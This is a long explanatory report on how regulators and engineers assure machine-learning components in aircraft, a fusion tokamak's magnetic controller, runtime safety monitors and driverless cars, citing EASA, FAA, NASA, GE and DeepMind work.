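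In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the framework's four levels, which are based on how much a system leaves to people.

| AI level | What the system does | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information automatically | The system has no direct contact with its user and no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists with information, analysis or decisions | People decide and act |
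| 2 | Makes some decisions or takes some actions itself | People oversee it |
| 3 | Runs an operation largely by itself | People intervene little or not at all in real time |

These levels are separate from assurance levels, which depend on the harm a failure could do. A collision warning that a pilot has to obey within seconds would be AI level 1 because it only advises, but it could need a high assurance level.

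The central idea for data-driven systems is learning assurance, a set of planned activities that give enough confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required on new and disturbed inputs. Developers must document the data, test on independent data and provide the generalisation bounds discussed earlier. If they rely on the training software as evidence that the model is safe, that software must be qualified too. EASA would prefer applicants to avoid relying on the training software and concentrate on the finished model.

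EASA asks for two kinds of explanation. Engineers and inspectors need enough insight into the model to investigate its errors, while pilots need to understand its output quickly enough to use it. The system must also record data in service so that investigators can reconstruct what it did before an accident.

EASA began turning this into law on 10 November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. It responds to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which sets requirements for high-risk systems. EASA says the proposal supports the use of AI in the areas of aviation named in the Act, and that the framework could later serve other areas. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so it leaves out AI level 3.

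The public comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual fields such as aerodromes. On 3 June 2026, the agency published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit logic and knowledge, and AI level 3. EASA's proposed guidance therefore covers aircraft that operate with nobody on board to intervene, although its regulations for systems that only assist the pilot are unfinished.

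EASA can still approve a product under special conditions written for that project. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that several manufacturers had already applied, and that they expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, the head of EASA's AI programme later said that a system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026. There is no public sign that either happened. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 lists the agency's recent guidance, proposals and research, but no approved system. An approval could have gone unannounced, though EASA would be unlikely to leave its first one off that list.

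### A network that suggests a cruising altitude

The FAA became involved around 2022 and prefers to learn from actual applications. In its 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the FAA tells applicants to use the existing safety process wherever it works and to add new methods only where it clearly doesn't. The FAA wants to begin with frozen models in minor functions and to gain experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. Where existing guidance doesn't settle a question, the applicant and the FAA work out an answer and record it in an issue paper for that project.

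Collins Aerospace used this route for a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests a good altitude to the pilot. The altitude at which an airliner flies most efficiently generally rises as it burns fuel and gets lighter, and also depends on wind and temperature. Collins replaced an algorithm that needed a lot of computing with a compact neural network. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, and a poor one would mostly waste fuel, so the function needs only level D.

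Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and operating conditions. It also explained how the engineers had collected and selected the training data, which tools and settings they had used for training, and how accurate and reliable the network was in tests. The FAA held the network to the usual requirements even though it was a small part of a larger program.

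The company's Kyle Ford said on a conference panel that this took more than a year of direct work with the FAA. "It wasn't a new capability; the goal was to test the certification path itself," he said (quoted in Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

The issue paper approves a method for Collins to show that its network version of the function complies with several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. A company with a different network still has to make its own case, and the paper provides no precedent above level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that novel algorithms "can be certified under existing processes", but they describe an agreement on how to show compliance, a step that comes before product approval. They don't mention any aircraft flying with the network.

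This network is unusually easy to check. As with the ACAS Xu table, engineers already had a trusted source of right answers. Here it was the old algorithm, which was slow but could presumably compute an answer for any input. If such a function had five inputs and the engineers tried 20 values of each, there would be 20⁵ = 3.2 million combinations. At one second per combination, the old algorithm would take 37 days on one computer, or about nine hours on a hundred. No algorithm can supply the right answers for a network that finds runways in photographs, so Daedalean had to pay people to mark the runways.

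### Process or finished model?

In its roadmap, the FAA favours standards that industry agrees on, but it has doubts about this draft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the model they install. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to write requirements and supply evidence. The examples below are illustrative and don't come from Collins.

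| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for a cruising-altitude network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the data used to build the model | The average difference from the old algorithm's altitude |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | What it suggests if someone enters an impossible weight |
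| Expected error | A statistical estimate of the error in use | How far its suggestions will be from the best altitude on new flights |
| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good the calculated output is | How sure the engineers are that a suggestion is within 1,000 feet of the best altitude |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | The effect of 100 kg more fuel |
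| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Whether they include a nearly empty aircraft in very cold air |

If the function suggests only standard altitudes 2,000 feet apart, then at some weight one extra kilogram will change the suggestion by 2,000 feet. Even a perfect network would therefore fail a requirement that small changes have small effects. The applicant would have to allow a step to the neighbouring altitude and forbid larger ones.

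The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour is also narrower than the one engineers use for ordinary software, where it includes anything the program does that nobody asked for. If a landing system mistakes a river for a runway on a clear day, within its operational design domain, the FAA's definition treats this as an error, not as unintended behaviour. It treats placing the runway two metres too far to the left the same way. A pilot would probably not consider these the same kind of mistake, but an average error doesn't distinguish them.

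Still, the FAA has a point about process. Developers can follow a good process and end up with a poor network because the task was too hard or there was too little data. Only measurements of the finished network will show this. But measurements are only as good as the data behind them, and an inspector needs records of the process to tell whether the developers used the test pictures to decide what to fix, as in the runway-sign study.

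The two regulators are closer than the dispute suggests. EASA's objectives include measured performance on independent data, bounds on generalisation and tests of sensitivity, and the committee describes its draft as performance-based. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), NASA's advice to the FAA, also recommends both kinds of evidence. It calls for proof that the data are representative and accurate and that the model handles unfamiliar inputs, as well as records from every stage of development. There is still no settled way to judge an applicant who is strong in one kind of evidence and weak in the other, such as a company with excellent test results that bought its training data from a supplier who kept no records.

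A manufacturer that sells in both the United States and the EU may have to make its case to each regulator separately. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the extra cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. They suggest joint pilot projects and wider use of the US-EU agreement to accept each other's safety findings. Until then, they advise companies to build learned components as separate modules that can meet whichever regulator's requirements are stricter.

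### Does assurance need reinventing?

Some engineers think the discussion makes too much of the technology. "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance," Ford told the conference panel. He argued that engineers verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on the safety of the system, and that the pilot doesn't care whether a neural network or ordinary software produces the behaviour. A frozen network also always gives the same output for the same input.

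This is a fair description of Recommended Cruise Level, where engineers can compare the network's behaviour with known answers across its whole range. It is less convincing for a network that interprets camera images. Repeatability means little if the aircraft never sees exactly the same picture twice, and a network can be reliably wrong about a snowy runway. At the higher levels of conventional assurance, inspectors also want to see why each piece of code is there, as well as how the software behaves.

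Another panelist, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation, saw more that was new. Joby's autonomous flight system uses machine learning only for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness, and conventional methods for the rest. Durand said developers must prove that their training data represent the weather, lighting and geometry the aircraft will meet, which he called hard but manageable. He also wants the aircraft to detect when a model fails and fall back to a safe mode. Both demands add evidence or equipment that a conventional program might not need.

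Durand would also like companies to update trained models from time to time without recertifying them from the beginning, but regulators have not yet said how. Under EASA's guidance, even a change to the computer that runs the network requires the developer to work out which objectives to recheck.

### Arguing from intent, correctness and innocuity

The FAA and NASA are considering another way to show compliance for software that existing standards don't suit. An applicant would argue that the product has three Overarching Properties, and could choose any evidence that supports the argument. Michael Holloway set out the definitions of these properties in 2019.

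| Property | Meaning | For a system that steers an aircraft along the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written requirements are correct and complete with respect to what people want | The requirements demand enough accuracy in every kind of light in which the aircraft will land |
| Correctness | The product does what the requirements say in all foreseeable operating conditions | Tests show that it achieves this accuracy |
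| Innocuity | Any part of the product that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect | Nothing else the network has learned can steer the aircraft off the runway |

Intent is close to validation and correctness to verification. Innocuity takes over the job that engineers otherwise give to traceability and structural coverage.

Engineers at GE have tried this approach on neural networks for several years, starting with a level D example. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a hypothetical level A system. After touchdown, the system uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centre line and the angle at which it is pointing, and the autopilot steers accordingly. The report was written for the FAA but is not FAA policy.

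#### What takes the place of spare code

Nobody can separate the weights that the requirements call for from the rest of a network, so Paul and colleagues have engineers search for unwanted outcomes instead of unwanted code. The engineers list every way the network could contribute to a dangerous failure of the aircraft, then write a requirement to deal with each one, either for the network or for the equipment that receives its output. If they have dealt with every item, they conclude that no part of the network can do unacceptable harm.

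The conclusion follows only if the list of failure conditions is complete. Paul and colleagues admit in a footnote that it is hard to prove mathematically that engineers have identified every failure condition of a real-world system. This is a serious gap because innocuity is supposed to protect against effects that nobody thought of. The gap may have no remedy for a network that works with camera images.

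#### Three cameras that may agree on the wrong answer

One item on the list is a wrong output for an ordinary image that the network hasn't seen before. Since no requirement on the network can rule this out, the design has three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each with its own network. The flight management computer compares the results and must report a failure if all three disagree for ten cycles in a row.

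If one network goes wrong, the other two can outvote it, but if all three make the same mistake, the computer raises no alert. The example network gives some reason to worry about this. Its error score was 15.7 on night-time pictures, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud, and darkness affects all three cameras at once. The training pictures came from a simulator and show a single runway from a camera on the right wing, so they provide no evidence about how the network would perform with the other two cameras.

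#### When refusing to answer is also catastrophic

A filter in front of each network rejects pictures unlike its training data. In most of the systems discussed so far, a rejected picture does little harm because the pilot can see the runway. In this system, however, the safety assessment classes a loss of steering guidance as catastrophic, just like wrong guidance. A stricter filter makes wrong guidance rarer but a loss of guidance more likely. If a pilot is supervising, an announced failure at least gives them a moment to take over. GE's engineers also consider a version with nobody to take over, where the announcement helps only if other equipment can steer the aircraft.

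Paul and colleagues present their argument as a framework, and an applicant would still have to support its premises with evidence. They leave open how to define an unusual picture precisely enough to build the filter, and how to tell whether a data set represents a complicated environment. They also don't know how to assign a failure probability to a network as one would to a sensor. Pai attempted this for a level D function, and even there the estimate depended on how the network's misses were spread.

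### Why nobody has agreed on levels A and B

The most direct reason is that no one knows how much evidence would be enough. Agogino and colleagues list many kinds of evidence that a learned component needs, but explicitly leave open how much is enough for a given level of danger. Supporting the customary limit also takes 100 times as much failure-free testing at level B as at level C.

Regulators accept conventional software without such tests because they have come to trust the process behind it over decades of service, and learning assurance has no comparable record. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA is keeping machine learning out of levels A and B for now because operational experience is limited and accepted techniques are lacking. The committee's first edition has the same limit because its members, who include the regulators, work by consensus and haven't agreed on anything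 higher.

Designers of conventional systems can sometimes reach a high level by combining independent parts that each meet a lower one. EASA doesn't currently let designers assign a lower level to a learned part on this basis. That appears to rule out the argument Dmitriev's group made for its two runway-sign networks, and it would also prevent a company from building a level B function out of two level C networks.

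Both regulators hope to gain experience at the lower levels first. Some of it will carry over to higher levels, such as how to keep records of data and how to preserve a model's behaviour on the aircraft's computer. But the easiest functions to approve at level D are those like Recommended Cruise Level, with a few numerical inputs and a known right answer. Even many years of flawless service from such functions would provide very little evidence about whether a network can find the centre line of an unfamiliar runway in the rain. Cofer's proposal to admit very simple networks up to level A would open the higher levels only to functions like Recommended Cruise Level. It would still exclude GE's runway system, whose network is very small but works from camera pictures.

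## Learned controllers for aircraft and fusion plasmas

A learned controller sends its commands straight to the machine, unlike GE's runway network, which interprets a picture and leaves the steering to an autopilot. Each of the controller's commands changes the measurements it receives next, so a small error can compound within seconds or even milliseconds.

NASA flew an F-15 fighter with neural networks that kept learning in flight, so its controller could change during every test. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a network in simulation and then used it to control the plasma in a fusion experiment. That network stayed fixed, but it had learned everything from a simulator, so someone had to show that the simulator was close enough to the real machine.

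### How the F-15's networks learned in flight

In 1984 the US Air Force lost a B-1A bomber because its wings had swept to a new angle without the matching transfer of fuel. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives this as an example of a change too large for a fixed control system. NASA hoped that a self-adjusting controller would keep more aircraft flying after damage or a failure. The first version of its Intelligent Flight Control System estimated how the aircraft's aerodynamics had changed. The second, which NASA began flying in early 2006, corrected the controls directly and needed no information about what had broken.

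When the pilot moves the stick, a reference model computes how a well-behaved aircraft would respond, such as how fast its nose should rise. The controller then uses simplified equations of the aircraft to choose positions for the control surfaces, and ordinary feedback corrects any difference between the desired and measured motion. After damage, the equations are wrong, so the feedback has to make large corrections. The networks add commands to make those corrections smaller.

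The networks are tiny. The one for pitch multiplies seven inputs, such as the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), by seven weights and adds the results. The networks for roll and yaw have six and ten weights. Eighty times a second, the software changes each weight W by

ΔW = −G (eB + L|e|W) Δt

Here e is the correction the feedback is making, B is the input that W multiplies, and Δt is 0.0125 seconds. G sets the speed of learning, and the term with L pulls the weight back towards zero.

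Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe two restraints on this learning. Each weight has an upper and a lower limit, and each input to the learning rule has a dead zone, a range of small errors that the rule ignores. To choose the dead zones, engineers flew an undamaged aircraft fairly aggressively in the simulator and added 20% to the errors they saw.

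These networks have only 23 weights in all, so they avoid the opacity that makes larger ones untraceable. An engineer can tell, for example, that the fourth weight of the pitch network feeds the roll command into pitch control. But that weight changes during flight, and nobody can predict its final value beforehand.

### More stability, but sometimes worse handling

The test aircraft had canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, which moved with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft balanced. To simulate damage, NASA multiplied that movement by a negative number, so the canards moved the wrong way and made the aircraft less stable. The table shows the gain and phase margins that Bosworth measured in flight for the pitch control loop.

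| Multiplier (normal = 1) | Margins without learning | Margins with learning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.3 dB, 47° | 6.3 dB, 47° |
| −1.0 | 3.1 dB, 41° | 6.5 dB, 47° |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB, 28° | 4.6 dB, 41° |
| −1.5 | 1.7 dB, 17° | 5.0 dB, 46° |

In the last row, an 18% loss of gain would have made the aircraft unstable without learning. With learning, it could have lost 44%.

The other simulated failure froze the left stabilator, one of the two horizontal tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. Pulling the stick then had only half its usual effect on pitch and also rolled the aircraft. Two test pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the average rating was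 4 without learning and 5 with it, so the networks had made the aircraft harder to fly. One pilot rated its roll control at 7 after running into a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and make it worse.

These averages come from very few ratings. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes list three ratings for this failure without learning and two with it. The pilots were also learning. One rated the damaged aircraft 5 on his first attempt and 3 on his second, without help from the networks.

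To explain the oscillation, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights recorded in flight into a mathematical model of the aircraft and varied them one at a time. In a flight with the stabilator frozen 2° from its normal position, the pitch network's fourth weight had grown and made the roll response abnormal. A larger value of one weight in the roll network would have fixed this, but that weight hardly moved. The oscillation was dangerous, but the errors during it were smaller than the dead zone meant to stop the network from overreacting, so the network did not correct it.

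Burken's group traced other problems to the choice of inputs. One input was almost a copy of the error signal that drove the learning, so its weight tended to grow in one direction. Commands took 50 to 60 milliseconds to travel between the learning processor and the flight computer. This delay caused errors, which increased the weight, and the larger weight caused oscillations that produced more errors.

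The redesigned version removed that input, used a single dead zone for each axis and learned more slowly during abrupt manoeuvres. In a test of quick banks from side to side with the frozen stabilator, the largest error in roll rate was about 14° per second without learning and 7° per second with it. The average rating in formation flight improved to 3.

### Testing a controller that keeps changing

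The two pilots each flew three versions of the frozen-stabilator failure. Without learning, the aircraft responded almost identically to all three in gentle flying. When learning was on, the same software ended up with different weights on each flight. Two of the six resulting controllers were prone to oscillation, which a test of any one of the other four would not have revealed.

Bosworth found that the weights often didn't settle after a failure, especially a severe one, so engineers often had no settled controller to test as they would a fixed design. When the pilot repeated a test in which he moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed, the weights changed again and one of them reached its limit. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely but had less margin against instability at high frequencies. The learning rule received no measurement of that margin, so it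 could respond only once oscillations began.

Bosworth had to treat the weights as constant to calculate margins. He used their averages during the test, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary, and found that values from other moments gave reasonably similar results. The figures in the canard table therefore describe a controller with averaged weights, whereas the actual weights kept changing during the test.

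NASA's design came with a mathematical proof that the weights and the tracking error stay within bounds. That may not be enough for a regulator to approve the learning rule instead of the weights. The proof rules out weights that grow forever, but an oscillation can stay within bounds and still make formation flying dangerous. Testing just five allowed values for each of the 23 weights would require 5²³, or about 12 million billion, combinations at a single speed and altitude, and would still leave out the changes from one combination to another.

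Aviation's draft standard avoids the problem by allowing only frozen models, which can't learn in flight. This rules out the ability NASA wanted, since retraining on the ground doesn't help a pilot who has just lost the use of half the tail. Engineers could train a fixed controller for each failure they expect, but learning in flight was attractive because it might cope with failures they hadn't expected.

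### One network for nineteen coils

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas, away from the walls. Physicists study plasmas of different shapes because a plasma's shape affects how well it keeps its heat. Engineers normally calculate the currents in the magnetic coils beforehand and add separate feedback controllers for the plasma's position, total electric current and shape. They must redo much of this work for every new shape.

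Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced those controllers with one network on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne whose vessel is 1.5 metres high. The network receives 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and the targets for the experiment, and sets the voltage on each of 19 coils. It updates the voltages 10,000 times a second and has 50 microseconds to compute each update. It has about 266,000 parameters, 20 times as many as one of the ACAS Xu networks, which were already slow to verify.

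The network learned by trial and error in a simulator. After every step, the training program compared the plasma's current, position and shape with their targets and combined the errors into a single score, the reward. Over many simulated experiments, it adjusted the network to increase the reward. Training used 5,000 copies of the simulator at once and usually took one to three days. Degrave and colleagues then ran the network on TCV without further adjustment. A conventional controller started each experiment and handed control to the network at a fixed moment.

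The errors in the table are root-mean-square values, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight. For the basic test, the researchers considered 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres reasonable targets.

| Experiment | Error in plasma current | Error in shape |
|---|---|---|
| Basic changes of current, position and shape | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Tall, narrow plasma | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape proposed for ITER, a larger tokamak, with extra heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
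| Negative triangularity (the usual D shape reversed) | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over several points | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

Because no instrument measures the plasma's shape directly, the researchers reconstructed it afterwards from magnetic measurements. This method is typically accurate to about 1 centimetre, so it may not resolve the smallest shape errors in the table.

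The network also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably do this too, but only after a lot of design work. To train the network for this, they mainly had to change the starting conditions and the reward.

### Steering clear of what the simulator gets wrong

The network no longer changed, so the researchers ran the same version they had tested. It is harder to establish whether what the network learned in simulation applies to a real plasma. A simulator accurate enough for every purpose would have been too slow for training, so the researchers used one that calculates the plasma's overall current and shape but not how heat and current spread inside it. A few adjustable numbers, including the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance, stand in for the missing physics.

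Nobody knows the right values of these numbers before an experiment. The researchers chose them at random for each simulated run, from ranges found in earlier TCV data. The network didn't receive the values, so it had to learn commands that work across the full ranges. The simulator also added the noise and delays of the real sensors, and the delays and voltage offsets of the real power supplies.

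The researchers knew that the simulator was wrong in some conditions, so they trained the network to avoid them, a technique they call learned-region avoidance. If the simulated plasma entered such a condition, the program either reduced the reward or stopped the run with a large penalty. TCV's power supplies, for example, can stick at zero when a coil's current changes direction and the controller commands too little voltage. The researchers penalised currents near zero, and the network learned to push the current through zero with a higher voltage.

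This method covers only known faults. It also gives no guarantee during operation, because the penalties affect what the network learns in training but don't block commands on the real machine. If an unknown error in the simulator causes a risky manoeuvre to be rewarded, the network will tend to learn that manoeuvre, as can happen in the search for radio-chip shapes. Degrave and colleagues raise a related worry that giving their controller a memory, which might remove some small persistent errors, could also let it adapt too closely to the simulator.

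#### What a good match can leave out

NASA also had to show that its simulator was accurate. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, recorded the pilot's stick, pedal and throttle movements during a flight with a frozen stabilator and fed them into the simulator. The simulated aircraft moved very much like the real one.

That is good evidence about the aircraft, but it leaves out the pilot's reactions. The recorded movements stay the same whatever the simulated aircraft does, whereas a pilot-induced oscillation arises because the pilot responds to each swing. A simulator could pass this comparison and still fail to predict the most serious problem of the 2006 flights. Validation has to test the simulator on the behaviour that matters for safety, with every part of the feedback loop responding to the others.

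#### A power plant cannot practise its failures

The researchers could test the network by running it on TCV, where the worst likely outcome was a disruption, in which the plasma suddenly escapes control and releases its energy into the vessel. Degrave and colleagues say that their controllers avoid the conditions for disruptions in simulation but are not guaranteed to do so in reality. For machines that can't tolerate a disruption, they advise adding a simpler fallback controller or an automatic interlock.

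A large fusion power plant would store far more energy than TCV, so its operators could not cause disruptions to collect training data or to find out where the simulator fails. Demonstrating that a controller avoids disruptions also takes a long time. By the formula for failure-free testing, 3,000 experiments in a row without a disruption would support only a claim that the disruption rate is below one in 1,000.

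Degrave and colleagues are confident that the method will work on other tokamaks, because all existing ones obey the magnetic equations in the simulator and they see no reason to expect future ones to differ. But the simulator also needs ranges for pressure and resistance. These came from earlier experiments on TCV, and a new machine has no earlier experiments. In a power plant, the fusion reactions would also heat the plasma, and this simulator doesn't model how heat moves through it.

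Other work is less advanced or less direct. Degrave and colleagues cite an earlier project that used reinforcement learning to plan control signals for the South Korean tokamak KSTAR and tested them there. Planning signals in advance is easier than correcting the coils 10,000 times a second. In May 2024, Google DeepMind released the code of another plasma simulator, TORAX, which lets other laboratories compare its predictions with their own experiments.

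### The F-15's first monitor reacted too late

NASA's engineers worried most about a runaway command that would quickly drive a control surface to one side and hold it there. A single fault could cause this because the learning software ran on one processor with no backup. The main flight computers, which had four redundant channels, therefore monitored the aircraft and could switch off the networks and return to conventional control.

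Larson and colleagues' first monitor compared altitude, speed, acceleration and other measurements with fixed limits. When they simulated a runaway in pitch, the monitor reacted at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a simulated runaway in roll, the monitor never reacted because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit, although the engineers considered the motion unacceptable.

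The engineers then added a "floating limiter", which monitors the network's command rather than the aircraft's motion. It keeps a slow-moving window around the command. Quick changes back and forth stay inside the window, but a command that keeps moving in one direction soon reaches the edge. The limiter then holds the command back and stops the learning. If the command is still at the edge after a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll and yaw, conventional control takes over. This kept the pitch runaway to about 2.3 g, within the pilots' limit of a 2 g change from steady flight at 1 g.

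To check the loads on the airframe, the engineers simulated a runaway at every half-second of each test manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. In one example, the forward fuselage would have carried more than twice its design load without the limiter, and less than 80% of that design load with it. But with the limiter, pilots could not pull the stick back faster than the window moved, and in simulations of the most severe failures the limiter sometimes switched the networks off almost as soon as they started.

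### Simplex and the last safe moment to brake

A runtime monitor of this kind is easiest to justify in an arrangement called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. An unverified, high-performance controller runs the system while a simpler, verified controller stands by, and a decision module switches to the verified controller when the system nears the edge of its safe region (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026, *GURU*). That edge must be set where the verified controller can still recover the system. The F-15's first monitor triggered only once the acceleration was already excessive, when it was too late to recover.

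Suppose a learned controller drives an automatic baggage cart across an airport at v = 10 metres per second, towards a parked trailer. The fallback is to brake at b = 2.5 metres per second squared. The cart needs v²/2b = 20 metres to stop, but a monitor that waits until the trailer is 20 metres away will fail.

The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.4 seconds to act, so up to t = 0.5 seconds can pass before the cart begins to slow. During that time the learned controller might be accelerating as hard as the motor allows, say at a = 1 metre per second squared. The distance sensor may also be wrong by s = 1 metre. The monitor therefore has to switch at a distance of

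d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b + s = 5 + 0.1 + 22.1 + 1 = 28.2 metres

If it waited until 20 metres, the cart could hit the trailer at 6 metres per second, even with a perfect sensor. The table shows how the distance changes with the conditions.

| Conditions | Distance at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|
| As above | 28.2 m |
| Delay of 1 second instead of 0.5 | 35.7 m |
| Wet ground, braking at 1.5 m/s² | 42.9 m |
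| Dry ground, speed of 15 m/s | 56.7 m |

The calculation doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, because the cart stops in time whatever the controller commands. The controller may be a network with millions of weights, and it may even keep learning. The engineers don't need a list of its mistakes, which they would need for a safety net. They have to verify the brakes, the sensor and the switch, and conventional methods can handle all three.

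They also have to verify the assumptions. If the sensor has a range of only 40 metres, the monitor must keep the cart below about 9.6 metres per second on wet ground, because at a higher speed the cart might not detect a trailer in time to stop. If the monitor is set for dry ground when the ground is wet, the proof no longer applies. The formula covers a stationary trailer, but not a vehicle that drives towards the cart or one that follows too closely and hits it from behind.

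### When there is nothing safe to switch to

Simplex needs a fallback that works from whatever state the learned controller leaves the machine in. NASA first flew its simulated failures with the networks off, so it knew that pilots could cope with them without learning. But conventional control may be unable to fly an aircraft with real damage, and the monitor would then switch off the only controller that might save it. GE's runway system has a similar difficulty, because losing its guidance would also be catastrophic. Nobody had designed a conventional controller for TCV's twin plasmas, though an experiment can at least end early.

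The monitor must also be able to measure how close the danger is. The baggage cart's monitor can do this because a separate sensor measures the distance. If the monitor relied on the same network that finds the trailer in camera pictures, it would miss any trailer the network missed. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a network's own confidence cannot solve this problem, since it fails on the same inputs as the network. They are describing their own company's product, which is built around independent checks, but the overconfidence of Daedalean's networks on new runways supports their argument.

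Finally, the switch has to happen in time. AVSI concluded that Simplex monitors could keep a learned component adequately safe if they can detect and intercept bad behaviour quickly enough. In TCV's tall, narrow plasma, a small vertical displacement would grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.7 milliseconds without control. At that rate, 1 millimetre becomes 10 centimetres in 3.3 milliseconds, or 33 control steps, and the coils would probably no longer be able to pull the plasma back well before that. The F-15's limiter, which waited a tenth of a second in pitch, would have been at least 30 times too slow.

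The cart meets all three conditions because braking is a reliable fallback, the distance is measurable, and half a second is a short delay. Many uses of learned controllers meet them less well.

The FAA has funded research into the limits of such protection. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) assesses runtime assurance and contingency management (planning what an aircraft should do when something fails). It treats both as ways to reduce risk, but concludes that aviation still needs significant advances in safety assurance and certification before learned components can enter safety-critical systems. It recommends standards written specifically for AI and more research on real-time monitoring. The project ended in September 2024, so the report's conclusions are older than its publication date suggests.

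## Driverless cars: learned components already in service

Cars with learned components already carry passengers in American cities, while aviation regulators are still working out how to approve a neural network that could steer an aircraft. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. According to Waymo, they had covered 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. The cars depend on neural networks to recognise pedestrians and other traffic, and no regulator has required Waymo to verify those networks the way aircraft developers verify software.

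American law allows learned components in driverless cars because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard covers software that does all the driving. The safety target is also less strict than aviation's, so a large fleet can collect useful evidence within a few years.

### Who has to approve a car

In the United States, a manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and then sells it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards but doesn't approve vehicles beforehand. NHTSA says the standards cover only a relatively small part of a vehicle. They deal with such things as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags, and are mostly written for vehicles with a human driver.

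A car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet the standards even if a computer drives it. Most driverless taxis so far have met them this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer that wants to leave out the controls can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Techdirt reports that Amazon's taxi company Zoox obtained one in the summer of 2026. In September NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla had broken the rules by putting its Cybercab taxis on the road in Austin.

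NHTSA's main powers apply after something goes wrong. It can investigate a defect and order a recall, and since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) said that it might be too early for special standards and that the agency would use its defect powers as small fleets appeared. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was now developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

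Countries in the European Union use type approval, in which an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The authority decides instead of the manufacturer, but it still needs to know what evidence to accept for a neural network.

### The United Nations rules of 2026

A United Nations forum on vehicle rules tried to answer that question in June 2026 by adopting two closely related regulations for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the supporters.

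One of the two is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, but it has no automatic effect on American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting the text and to notify the forum if it can't. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), published before the final vote, the law firm Sidley says the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations.

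The other, Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals. It is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives members six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The EU incorporates regulations made under this agreement into its own type approval system (European Commission, 2025).

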